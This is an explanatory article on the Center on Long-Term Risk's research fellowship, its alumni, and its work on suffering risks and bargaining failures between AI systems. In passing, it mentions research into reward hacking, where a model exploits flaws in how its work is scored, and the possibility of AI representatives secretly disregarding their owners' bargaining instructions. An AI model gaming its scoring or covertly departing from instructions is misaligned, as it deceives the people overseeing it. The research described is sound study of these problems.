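# Research fellowships and alumni of AI conflict and suffering-risk organizations

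## The organizations, the concern they teach, and how influence can be judged

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research charity in London that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause very large-scale suffering, above all through conflict between AI systems. Since 2020 it has run a paid summer research fellowship. CLR's *Team* page lists 65 participants in the seven yearly cohorts up to 2026. Some stayed at CLR, and others went to AI safety organizations, universities or grantmakers. It is fairly easy to find out where they went, but harder to tell whether they carried CLR's concerns into their later work. Judging that first requires an account of what those concerns are.

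### Suffering risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) defines "significant" as significant relative to expected future suffering, so an event could be dreadful by historical standards and still not qualify. The nearest thing to a precedent in Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* is factory farming, which by 2020 killed about 70 billion land animals a year.

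DiGiovanni, a 2020 fellow who now leads part of CLR's research, sorts s-risks by how they would come about. Incidental s-risks are side effects, as when a civilization runs vast numbers of digital minds for labor or research without regard for whether they suffer. Agential s-risks are intentional, as when a sadistic ruler uses powerful technology to cause suffering, or an AI system inflicts it as a means to some other end. Natural s-risks would arise without any agent causing them. For example, wild animals on other planets could suffer as they do on Earth, with nobody to help them.

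The argument for working on this now has three premises: people today can predictably affect the long-term future, preventing intense suffering is among the most important ways to do so, and a few worst-case outcomes account for much of the suffering at stake. AI matters mainly to the first premise, which faces the objection that nobody can trace the effects of most actions across centuries. DiGiovanni replies that some states of the world, once entered, last for a very long time, and that a powerful AI system that kept its goals fixed could bring one about. Developers may then be able to influence the distant future by influencing the goals of the first such systems.

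DiGiovanni's guide also covers the argument's weak points. There is no direct evidence for s-risks, most intelligent agents have uses for their resources other than causing suffering, and the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Someone who expects the future to be very good on the whole may well accept the rest of the argument but still rank preventing extinction above preventing s-risks.

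### Conflict that leaves every side worse off

AI conflict means costly conflict between powerful AI systems, or between the parties they act for. It includes carried-out threats and failed bargaining. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* uses "costly" in a sense taken from economics, meaning that there was another outcome everyone involved would have preferred. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system at least about as capable as a person across most tasks.) In a bargaining failure, that better outcome was an agreement the sides could have reached.

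A small example shows how even very capable systems could end up there. Two AI systems must divide 10 units of some resource. Each irrevocably commits to demanding either 7 or 3 before learning the other's demand. If the demands total 10 or less, each system gets what it demanded. Otherwise, the systems carry out the threats that backed their demands, and the fight destroys the resource and leaves each system a further 2 units worse off.

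A system that demands 3 gets 3 whatever the other side does. A system that demands 7 gets 7 if the other side demands 3, and −2 if the other side also demands 7. If *p* is the probability that the other side demands 3, demanding 7 is worth 7*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 9*p* − 2, on average, which is more than 3 when *p* exceeds 5/9. A system that puts *p* at 60% therefore expects 3.4 units from demanding 7 and commits to it. If both systems reason this way, their demands add up to 14 and both end at −2. Any division of the 10 units would have been better for both, even one system taking everything, because the other would still have had 0.

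Clifton calls this miscoordination, and incompatible commitments are the central example. The same analysis, which builds on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, covers two other main causes of conflict between rational agents. One is private information. A country may attack because it thinks its rival will probably give up quickly, and sometimes it is wrong. The other is the inability to make binding promises, as when a country strikes a rising neighbor because the neighbor cannot credibly promise restraint later.

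AI systems might be much better than people at solving these last two problems, for instance by letting a counterpart inspect a copy of themselves. Clifton doubts this would be enough. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build the tools to avoid one, and credibility doesn't help an agent that must commit before it knows what others have committed to. A greater ability to commit can even make matters worse, because it makes threats more tempting.

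Having each system do what its owner wants does not help much either, since both systems in the example may be serving their owners faithfully. Stefan Torges (2021), in *[Link post] Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argued on these grounds that successfully aligning AI systems, or getting them to do what their developers or users intend, does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, set out conditions that would have to hold for separate work on conflict to add anything.

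Conflict can lead to suffering through threats. A threat targets something the other side cares about. If the other side cares about the welfare of sentient beings, carrying out the threat may involve making them suffer, even though no party wants that for its own sake. One proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, whatever the original bargaining would have produced. The two systems in the example could agree beforehand to forgo the 2 units of extra damage while still choosing their demands as if the damage were real. A clash would then leave them at 0, and no other result would change.

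### The two organizations

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited means. CLR became an independent charity at the end of 2021 and has nine staff. According to its *About us* page, it is funded by individual donors and institutions such as Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and its main ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering, including that of animals and possible artificial minds. It now describes two research agendas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on model personas, the stable patterns of character traits that a language model displays. The second focuses on traits such as spitefulness and sadism. The Center for Reducing Suffering is a separate nonprofit whose top priority is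 to avoid worst-case futures. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry, and it publishes free books and essays on s-risks and on ethical views that give priority to suffering. Baumann also sits on CLR's board of trustees.

### What a CLR fellow does

The standard fellowship lasts about two months between June and September, usually at the London office. A CLR researcher, or sometimes an outside expert, supervises each fellow. According to CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship 2023* page, the fellow and supervisor agree on an individual project and meet weekly, and the fellow joins team meetings and occasionally presents the work.

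On its current *Summer Research Fellowship* page, CLR gives career development as the program's main purpose, and polished output comes second. Fellows learn about s-risks, improve their skills and test whether research suits them. Some started their main project more than a month into the program, which left a few weeks for it.

CLR names four kinds of people who have often taken part:

- people very early in their careers, some still in high school, who have a strong interest in s-risks and want to see whether research suits them;
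- people who are seriously considering a move into s-risk research, or a job at CLR;
- people with a strong focus on s-risk who want a career elsewhere, and first want a better grasp of which large-scale strategies might reduce it;
- people with research experience, for example from a PhD, whose interests overlap with CLR's and who want to work with its researchers for a few months. CLR says that this includes people who do not strongly prioritize s-risk themselves.

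This mixture matters for judging influence, because a fellow in the fourth group may leave with the same priorities as before even if everyone considers the summer a success. The projects vary as much as the people, so having been a CLR fellow doesn't prove that someone worked on AI conflict. CLR lists seven publications that began as fellowship projects, and judging by their titles, only one is directly about cooperation or conflict between AI systems. Others concern models of expanding alien civilizations, industry self-governance and whether to expect the future to be good. More recently the emphasis has shifted to language models, and CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists six of that year's eight fellows as working on the persona agenda.

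### How a concern could spread

The most direct route to influence is hiring. CLR says that most of the researchers it hired over the last four years had been fellows, and its managing director, Tristan Cook, was a fellow in 2021. Hiring fellows sustains a small field but does not spread its ideas to anyone new.

Jobs elsewhere could do that, if the person keeps working on the subject or at least raises it with colleagues. Co-authorship could also do it, without anyone changing jobs. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), the one clear conflict paper among CLR's seven, has two 2020 fellows, Julian Stastny and Alex Lyzhov, among its authors, along with Allan Dafoe, an AI governance scholar from outside CLR. People can also set up new institutions, which then fund and hire others. CLR helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foundations of Cooperative AI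 Lab.

Four questions help to tell these kinds of spread apart, and they get steadily harder to answer.

Staff pages and announcements usually show whether a person moved to another organization. Hjalmar Wijk, for example, was a fellow in 2022 and was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by the end of that year.

*Does the person work on conflict in the new post?* Often they don't, or outsiders can't tell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead researcher at CLR rather than a fellow, left for OpenAI in 2022. He explained in CLR's annual review that he had mostly been doing AI forecasting, and that this work benefits from being inside a lab. He may well have taken CLR's ideas about conflict with him, and he continued some joint projects with CLR colleagues, but conflict was not the reason he took the job.

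*Did colleagues with no CLR link take it up?* This is the real test of whether the idea has spread. A yes requires work on conflict by people CLR never employed, taught or funded, and some sign that they got the idea from someone with a CLR link.

Inoculation prompting is the clearest candidate for a technique that others adopted without the motive behind it. It means adding an instruction during training that asks for an unwanted trait, so that the model shows the trait less when the instruction is absent. Daniel Tan, a 2025 fellow, says he developed the work behind it during his fellowship. Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) says it is interested in such methods because malicious personas are dangerous from an s-risk perspective. It also reports that concurrent and follow-up work at Anthropic found the technique effective against reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work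 is scored. A company can want to reduce reward hacking for the sake of product quality and ordinary safety. Some of Anthropic's work may also owe nothing to CLR, since CLR itself describes part of it as concurrent.

### Selection and counterfactual influence

A "yes" to any of these questions doesn't establish how much the fellowship contributed. A program's counterfactual influence is the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. This is hard to measure mainly because CLR selects people who are already likely to do the work it cares about. It made ten offers from 81 applications for the 2022 fellowship. In the 2023 round, it asked for alignment with its mission or a strong interest in one of its priority areas, and its decisions depended significantly on whether a mentor's research interests matched the applicant's.

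Lewis Hammond and Francis Rhys Ward, both fellows in 2021, show how difficult it is to judge influence. Both were already doctoral students and returned to their doctorates afterwards. Ward praised the fellowship for the freedom to pursue his own interests as part of his PhD, which is a real benefit but close to the opposite of a change of direction. Hammond said that it let him follow research threads he would not otherwise have had the capacity for, and he then started working part-time for the Cooperative AI Foundation. His case is equally consistent with the fellowship influencing him and with his continuing on a path he was already on.

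Suppose a student of multi-agent systems (many interacting AI programs) has an 80% chance of publishing on them without a fellowship. Seeing the publication then raises the odds that the fellowship was decisive by a factor of at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. For a student from an unrelated field with a 5% chance, the factor could be as high as 20. A publication is therefore weak evidence of the fellowship's influence if the fellow already studied the subject, but potentially strong evidence if the fellow changed subject. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed an offer would be better evidence still.

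CLR has openly said that it has not done this sort of work. In its 2022 review, it called the fellowship a springboard for junior researchers who then moved to the AI safety groups ARC and Redwood Research, the research organization Rethink Priorities and the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. It added in a footnote that it had not systematically assessed how far it had made a significant difference to these people's careers. CLR's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) contains a similar remark about its individual advice calls, which CLR believed had affected some meaningful career decisions.

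CLR mostly collected satisfaction ratings. The 2022 fellows gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 when asked whether they were glad to have taken part. Participants in a retreat that autumn did compare it with what they would otherwise have been doing, and on average rated it 8.1 times as valuable. But they had chosen to come and were judging the use of a few days, so their ratings are weak evidence of any effect on careers.

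Caution about discussing s-risks publicly also makes influence in this field harder to judge. CLR considers raising the salience of s-risks potentially harmful, so it has left much of its research unpublished. It also agreed to guidelines on how to discuss pessimistic views of the future, which advise nuance and a focus on practical questions. A former fellow's public silence about s-risks is therefore weak evidence either way, since they may have lost interest or may be taking the same care, and those who came from the fourth group may never have made s-risks a priority. A paper on bargaining between AI systems, a job description or a former fellow's own account of what changed is much stronger evidence.

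## From in-house research to the first fellowship, 2016 to 2020

Until 2020, ideas about s-risks and AI conflict spread beyond the group through researchers who moved on or outsiders who came to its workshops. In *Our plans for 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) recalls that until 2018 people working on s-risks had collaborated little with people working on extinction and other existential risks, although their philosophical views overlapped and both worried about AI. CLR thought its research had received less attention as a result. After asking for feedback, it cut back on public moral advocacy and put more effort into research. In 2019 it moved from Berlin to London, partly to be nearer to researchers there and in Oxford.

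### Caspar Oesterheld and safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld worked for the group from 2016 to 2018, when its research arm was still called the Foundational Research Institute. By 2020 he was at Duke University, where he and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer wrote *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game-playing* for a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. According to a footnote in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, some of the paper's conceptual ideas came from his time at the institute.

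The paper is about two owners who each delegate a negotiation to a representative, such as an AI system. Neither owner can be sure how the representatives will bargain, but the owners can still agree to change the game or the representatives' instructions before the bargaining starts.

In the earlier game over 10 units, each side demands 7 or 3, and the damage from a clash leaves both at −2. Disarming both sides would raise that to 0, but it can leave them worse off because it changes how they bargain. With the damage in place, a representative demands 7 only if *p*, the probability it assigns to the other side demanding 3, is more than 5/9 (56%). Without the damage, the threshold falls to 3/7 (43%), because demanding 7 is worth 7*p* and demanding 3 is worth 3. A representative that puts *p* at 50% would therefore settle for 3 before disarmament and demand 7 after it. If both representatives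 think this way, disarmament reduces their owners' payoffs from 3 units each to 0.

The safe Pareto improvement described earlier avoids this, because each representative still chooses its demand as if the damage were there.

| Each side's estimate that the other demands 3 | Original game | Damage removed | Damage removed, demands chosen as if it remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | both demand 3 and get 3 | both demand 7 and get 0 | both demand 3 and get 3 |
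| 60% | both demand 7 and get −2 | both demand 7 and get 0 | both demand 7 and get 0 |

The improvement is "safe" because the owners do at least as well in the last column as in the original game, and they don't need to know which row they are in. It does not prevent the clash in the 60% row, where both sides still end up with nothing when they could have had 5 units each. It also depends on the representatives following the instruction. If both secretly bargained as if the damage were gone, the owners would be back in the "damage removed" column.

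Oesterheld brought this line of work to a university and found a co-author there. But people can find the problem interesting without having a view on s-risks, so the paper is better evidence that the idea spread than that the concern behind it did. Oesterheld is now a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, where he helps run the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab.

### The 2019 workshops and a paper from Google

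In 2019 the group ran three workshops on s-risks from AI. Junior researchers met in Berlin for two days in March. In May, 21 researchers in AI safety and strategy met for two and a half days in the San Francisco Bay Area, including people from DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Participants rated the May workshop, on average, about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. In November, junior and more experienced researchers met near London for three days.

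The group also shared nine internal articles and working papers with workshop participants, which outsiders could not otherwise have read. It later reported that several researchers had become more involved in research relevant to s-risks, but did not name them.

The one named case is Adrian Hutter, who worked at Google in Zurich. CLR says that conversations at one of the 2019 workshops inspired his paper *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020). Hutter studied pairs of programs that play a simple game repeatedly and adjust their behavior after each round to earn higher rewards. Each program can predict how the other will play against it.

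This kind of prediction could go on forever, because each program's choice depends on the other's. Hutter solves this by making each program ignore its opponent with a small probability, at least one in a thousand. Suppose that both programs cooperate when they ignore the opponent, and otherwise copy the move they predict it will make. Every chain of predictions then eventually reaches an unconditional decision to cooperate, which both programs copy. Against an opponent that always defects, a program using the minimum probability defects 999 times in a thousand.

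Oesterheld had described this strategy in 2019, and Hutter wanted to know whether programs could learn something like it. The first test was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Simple learners always learned to defect. Programs that accounted for how their own behavior would change what the opponent learned reliably learned to cooperate, even in a version of the game with no later rounds in which to punish a defector.

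The second test, the game of chicken, went much worse. In this game, two drivers head towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. A program could use the same learning methods to push its opponent into swerving, but when both programs tried this, both could end up going straight, the same problem as with the two demands for 7.

Hutter also compared two of these learning methods, LOLA and SOS, in a third game. Owners did better when both chose SOS than when both chose LOLA, but each owner did better with LOLA whatever the other chose. Hutter concluded that competing owners would probably choose LOLA unless they coordinated. This conclusion fits the main theme of CLR's own work in 2020, that AI developers might reduce the risk of bargaining failure by coordinating on certain features of their systems.

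Of the work from this period, Hutter's paper comes closest to showing that people outside the group had taken up its ideas. He worked at an AI company, built on a former staff member's strategy, and got a result in the game of chicken that concerns the kind of failure CLR worried about. But it is a single paper, and its introduction presents the problem as one of machine learning and game theory and doesn't mention suffering. CLR included both this paper and the one from Duke in its list of public research for 2020, so the list is a poor guide to how much of the work was done in-house.

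### What the research agenda asked for

At the end of 2019 the group published a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. (Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.) Its primary author was Jesse Clifton, then a doctoral student in statistics who worked for the group part-time. The preface argues that conflict is among the most important, tractable and neglected sources of s-risk, and that threats against altruistic values may account for much of the suffering to be expected. The agenda asked researchers to work on six topics:

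- strategy and governance, including whether there will be one dominant AI system or several, whether attack or defense will have the advantage, and how governance could prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation;
- credibility, or how AI systems could make commitments that others believe, for example by reading each other's code;
- peaceful bargaining, including "surrogate goals", which give an AI system a harmless extra goal for opponents to threaten in place of something its owners care about;
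- present-day AI, and whether programs that learn from rewards can learn to solve social dilemmas;
- the behavior of human overseers and operators when people and AI systems deal with each other;
- the foundations of rational agency, including how agents with limited computing power should decide, and how to reason about agents whose decisions resemble one's own but whom one cannot affect.

CLR described its list of topics as a menu and expected to cover only a small part of it. The agenda omitted some subjects CLR considered very important, including the rights of digital minds and the risk from sadistic or otherwise malevolent people. Malevolence became a second focus the following year.

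The agenda does not seem to have attracted much discussion at first. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, a review of groups that prioritize the long-term future, NunoSempere (2021) noted that the version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, had received few comments. NunoSempere was not especially enthusiastic about the agenda, but admitted being confused about CLR and thought that a fair evaluation would require understanding its work better.

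CLR stopped holding workshops in 2020 because of the pandemic and decided against virtual ones. In the second half of the year it instead gave talks at OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, FHI and the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the Open Philanthropy Project. These were well-chosen audiences, since the organizations variously built AI, studied its risks, advised people on careers and funded research. But CLR reported no attendance figures and no project that came out of a talk, so the talks alone don't show that anyone went on to work on its ideas.

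### The first fellowship in numbers

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received 67 applications for its first summer research fellowship and made 11 offers (16%). All 11 accepted, but two postponed until 2021, leaving nine for the three-month program in 2020. CLR's current list of fellows has ten names under 2020, but the figure of nine dates from that year and is probably the more accurate count for that summer.

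CLR said that it had made at least four hires and two grants as a direct result. If these involved six different people, two-thirds of the nine participants went on to work for CLR or with its funding.

Four of the six people CLR hired for its research team in 2020 are on its list of 2020 fellows: Alex Lyzhov, Emery Cooper, Julian Stastny and Jia Yuan Loke. Loke worked part-time as a research assistant and also did operations work. The other two, Daniel Kokotajlo and Maxime Riché, are not on any of the lists of fellows. Kokotajlo already had a grant from the CLR Fund, CLR's grantmaking pool, when he published a 2019 post on the dangers of rushing into commitments before others do.

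The grants are harder to match. In 2020 the fund supported three junior researchers, Anthony DiGiovanni, Rory Svarc and Johannes Treutlein. DiGiovanni was a 2020 fellow, Svarc is on the 2021 list, and Treutlein isn't on any list. So the two grants that CLR credited to the fellowship were probably DiGiovanni's and Svarc's, and Svarc may have been one of the two people who postponed. If he did postpone, only five of the nine participants, or 56%, received a job or a grant.

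### Recruitment and spread

CLR called the hires and grants a good indication of the program's success and said it was still evaluating what fellows had gained. Its assessment is reasonable as far as recruitment goes, because CLR wanted a bigger research team and within months the fellowship had supplied most of that year's research hires.

But the figures cannot show that concern about AI conflict spread. If CLR had hired all nine fellows, its hiring rate would have been 100%, but no other organization would have gained a researcher. The figures also don't show how many of the four would have joined CLR without a fellowship. This was clearly possible, since Kokotajlo and Riché did.

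FHI ran its own six-week remote summer fellowship in 2020, taking 27 fellows from about 300 applications, or 9%. Its volunteer mentors came from six organizations, including OpenAI and the Open Philanthropy Project. By the end, one fellow had found a paid research job with a mentor. On hiring alone, FHI's program looks far less successful than CLR's, but its main aim was to help young people do better things for the long-term future than they otherwise would have done. Asked to compare the program with what they would have done otherwise, fellows rated it 8.6 out of 10 on average, and four said they had become more likely to work on things that matter for the long-term future. These are self-reports made soon after the program, but they do relate to its main aim. One of the 27, Megan Kinniment-Williams, became a CLR fellow the following year, so her later work can't be credited entirely to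 either program.

### What Michael Aird took with him

Michael Aird wrote the most detailed account by a 2020 fellow who left. He did not have a suffering-focused ethical view, so he resembles the people in CLR's fourth group. NunoSempere had suggested that CLR seemed "fairly disconnected" from other longtermist groups but had been good at mentoring or funding junior researchers, including Aird. Aird disagreed about the disconnection in his reply, *Quick bits of info / thoughts on the questions you raise re CLR*, and listed people who had moved between CLR and other groups. Nearly all were staff or former staff, which is unsurprising a year after the first cohort.

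Aird wrote that he had learned a lot, and that the other fellows whose views he knew felt the same. He had since recommended the fellowship to several people and drawn on its materials or other aspects when helping to design "one or more other research training programs". He added that he had not considered how much he had gained compared with what he would otherwise have done. A second former fellow replied that the fellowship was probably the best career decision they had made so far, and attributed 60–70% of the benefit to the network of people they had met. Aird agreed with another commenter that people with bad experiences might keep quiet.

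Aird also had some connection to CLR. CLR thanks him for extensive feedback in the acknowledgements of its 2020 review, which is copied on the forum page *Does the Center on Long-Term Risk get funding from the Long-Term Future Fund?*

By June 2021 Aird was working part-time at the research organization Rethink Priorities, where he later became a senior research manager. He did not name the programs in which he reused the fellowship's materials, so it is unclear whether any were at Rethink Priorities. His research topics changed after CLR, where one of his main topics had been malevolence. Rethink Priorities' *Senior Research Manager Michael Aird on Hear This Idea* mentions his experience investigating nuclear security, and the articles on his staff profile, Rethink Priorities' *Michael Aird*, include a forecasting tournament on nuclear risk and a survey about goals for AI governance. Aird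 describes passing on a way of training researchers, but does not claim to have passed on work about conflict between AI systems.

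## The 2021 fellows and the founding of cooperative AI institutions

In its second year, the summer research fellowship of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) grew from nine participants to fourteen. That year, CLR staff also helped set up two institutions for cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and the people who use them can reach jointly better outcomes. One of the fellows, Lewis Hammond, joined one of these institutions and still leads its research in 2026. He is the clearest example of a fellow taking the subject of AI conflict to an organization outside CLR, although he was already a doctoral student in a closely related field when he began the fellowship.

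### Two cohorts of seven

The 2021 fellowship ran from the end of June to the end of October. According to *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), one cohort consisted of Tristan Cook, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Euan McLean, Francis Priestland, Tom Shlomi, Rory Svarc and Gustavs Zilgalvis. The other consisted of Lewis Hammond, Sara Haxhia, Julia Karbing, Megan Kinniment-Williams, Jack Koch, Nicolas Macé and Francis Rhys Ward. A fifteenth person, Hadrien Pouget, had spent three months at CLR in the spring.

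Every fellow who answered CLR's survey gave 5 out of 5 for being glad to have taken part. They gave an average of 9.9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the program to a friend with a similar background. CLR did not report how many fellows answered, and neither question covered what they would otherwise have done with the summer.

Three of the fourteen took permanent positions at CLR, including Macé, who became a research analyst. Karbing and Kinniment received CLR Fund grants for self-study, which Karbing combined with community building. At least five fellows (36%) went on to work for CLR or with its funding, a smaller share than the year before, when perhaps six of nine did. This left more people who could take CLR's ideas elsewhere.

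It is less certain whether they had ideas about AI conflict to take with them. CLR's list of published fellowship projects includes three by 2021 fellows, none of which is about conflict between AI systems. Koch wrote two, one on the intentional stance (explaining a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and goals to it) and one on models of human cognition. Cook wrote the third, on expanding alien civilizations.

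In 2021, Nisan Stiennon, a CLR Fund grantee, wrote about higher-order game theory, and Vojtěch Kovařík wrote about objections to surrogate goals, mostly during a trial period at CLR. Both pieces dealt with cooperation and bargaining, but neither writer was a fellow. Judging by their titles, only about four of the twelve publications by CLR's staff were on conflict or strategic interaction. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote half of the twelve, and most of his were about AI forecasting. A summer fellow at CLR could easily have worked on something other than conflict or strategic interaction, as many of the staff did.

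### Two reasonable ideas of fairness

The main technical paper on AI conflict that year, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), came from the staff and a fellow from the first cohort. The paper is about what happens when two companies separately train AI systems to negotiate for them, and each company has a different but reasonable idea of a fair deal. Julian Stastny, the former fellow, did part of the research as an intern at CLR, and two NeurIPS workshops accepted the paper.

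In the earlier game over 10 units, an even split is an obvious compromise. Many real negotiations have no such compromise, because the possible agreements benefit the two sides by different amounts. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing.

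In the symmetric version, each person gets 3 from their favorite concert and 2 from the other. If they toss a coin to choose, each gets 2.5 on average. This is the fair choice under any impartial standard, meaning one that ignores which player is which.

In the asymmetric version, going to Bach gives the first player 4 and the second player 1, while Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Impartial standards now disagree:

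| Outcome | First player | Second player | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both go to Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| They toss a coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Bach gives the largest total payoff, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, and the coin toss gives the highest product of payoffs, the standard the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. Each option therefore has a respectable principle behind it, and each player can find a principle that suits them.

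Some demands are still unreasonable. If one outcome gave the two players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial standard would favor the second, and a player who held out for it would be greedy. Stastny and colleagues use "normative disagreement" only for cases in which the two systems follow different standards for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes, so negotiation can fail even if neither side is selfish or mistaken.

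### Training the agents separately

To see whether this happens to programs that learn, Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents in four repeated games. Two of the games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, had a single obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of their color, so both do best if each leaves the other's coins alone.

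The other two games left room for disagreement about fairness. They were the asymmetric concert game, played repeatedly, and a modified Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players could collect a "Cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, and one gained more from it than the other. Only the player of the matching color could collect a "Disagreement coin". The players' combined payoff was largest when they always went for the Cooperation coin. Under a standard that also counted inequality, the player who gained less could sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

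Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods, LOLA, which was one of the opponent-aware methods that Adrian Hutter had tested, and a form of tit-for-tat. In the tit-for-tat method, each agent learns a cooperative way to play, which does as well as possible by a chosen standard of fairness, and a punishing way to play, which minimizes the other player's reward. The agent starts by cooperating and switches to punishment when it detects a defection by the other player.

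Stastny and colleagues compared how agents performed with their training partners and with partners from other training runs. The key test was the second, which resembles the real situation of two companies whose systems first interact after deployment.

Scoring the results was awkward, because any single measure of success would have favored one idea of fairness. The solution was to score each outcome by every standard in the experiment and keep the highest score. For a standard *w*, the score is

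(*w*(outcome) − *w*(breakdown)) / (*w*(best possible outcome) − *w*(breakdown)).

A pair gets 1 if its outcome is ideal by at least one standard, and 0 if cooperation breaks down completely. A low score therefore means the outcome was poor by everyone's standard.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents generally cooperated as well with strangers as with their training partners. In the two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse with strangers that followed the same standard and usually much worse with strangers that followed a different one.

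LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness, but it failed in the concert game too. Some pairs of agents settled on Bach in training and others on Stravinsky, and agents from different pairs then failed to coordinate. Nobody had chosen these conventions, so two companies could end up with incompatible systems without having disagreed about what was fair.

In the concert game, the tit-for-tat agents didn't treat each other's choices as defection, so they had no way to react and kept going to different concerts. In the modified Coin Game, they sometimes mistook the other agent's idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

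### What flexibility gains and costs

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the partner is following a different standard. If so, it picks again at random from its own set. Otherwise, it punishes the partner. In the concert game, this prevented breakdown as long as the two agents' sets shared at least one standard.

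The scores in the modified Coin Game show how much difference it made. An agent labeled "total" accepts only the standard of the largest total, one labeled "equality" accepts only a standard that penalizes inequality, and one labeled "either" accepts both.

| First agent accepts | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
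| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

An inflexible "total" agent in the first role and an inflexible "equality" agent in the second scored only 0.12. Making only the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making only the first flexible raised it to 0.91, so flexibility on one side was enough to recover most of the loss.

The table also shows that disagreement was not always harmful, since the pair scored 0.92 with their standards swapped. This is probably because the two roles are unequal. If the player who gains less from the shared coins expects compensation and the better-off player doesn't accept this, a claim for compensation looks like theft. But if the better-off player is willing to compensate and the other never asks, they have no reason to fight.

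Flexible agents have a weakness, however. An agent that accepts either standard will follow "equality" whenever its partner accepts nothing else. In the concert game, the first player's flexible agent would then get 2 instead of the 4 it could have got at Bach. Its owner might prefer to send a stubborn agent and let the other side adapt. If both owners do this, bargaining breaks down again, as it did in the earlier example when both AI systems demanded 7.

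The paper's appendix shows that clever design can't remove this problem. Suppose that always going to Bach and always going to Stravinsky are both stable agreements, meaning that neither player can gain by departing from them alone. If the first player's agent holds out for Bach while the other holds out for Stravinsky, it can't average more than 2 per concert, which is what it would get by giving in. If it could, the Stravinsky agreement wouldn't be stable, because the first player would gain by holding out. By the same reasoning, the second player's agent can't average more than the 1 it would get by giving in. An agent that does better than this against a wide range of partners has to give up some of its stability, and others can exploit it.

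These experiments are small and make some generous assumptions. Each agent knew the other's exact goals, which real negotiators often have reasons to hide. The programmers wrote the list of acceptable standards and the rule for switching between them by hand. They also discarded some training runs, including those in which an agent meant to learn the largest-total outcome learned the more equal one instead. The experiments show that separately trained agents can fail in this way, but not how often commercial AI systems would.

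The paper is mixed evidence that CLR's ideas were spreading. Five of its six authors had worked for CLR or received its support. The sixth, Allan Dafoe, was at DeepMind and had already helped write that company's own research agenda on cooperative AI. CLR had found a collaborator at an AI company, but he was already interested in the subject. The paper cites commercial negotiations and high-stakes strategic decisions as motivation, and does not say that CLR studied bargaining in order to prevent suffering.

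### Money and people for two new institutions

CLR had also started to advise the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new nonprofit funder whose stated mission was to improve the quality of life of future generations. Based partly on CLR's recommendations, CERR committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which funds research and aims to build the field. CERR also gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, led by Vincent Conitzer. CAIF's records list a further $500,000 from the foundation to Conitzer's lab for 2021 to 2025.

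These sums are large for such a small field, but the money does not seem to have introduced new people to the idea. CLR admitted that it had not investigated promising areas systematically for CERR and had usually looked into opportunities it heard about through its existing network. Conitzer was already part of that network through his paper with Caspar Oesterheld on safe Pareto improvements. The grant let him do more of this work, and in the same year CLR's own fund gave Oesterheld a scholarship for graduate study in computer science.

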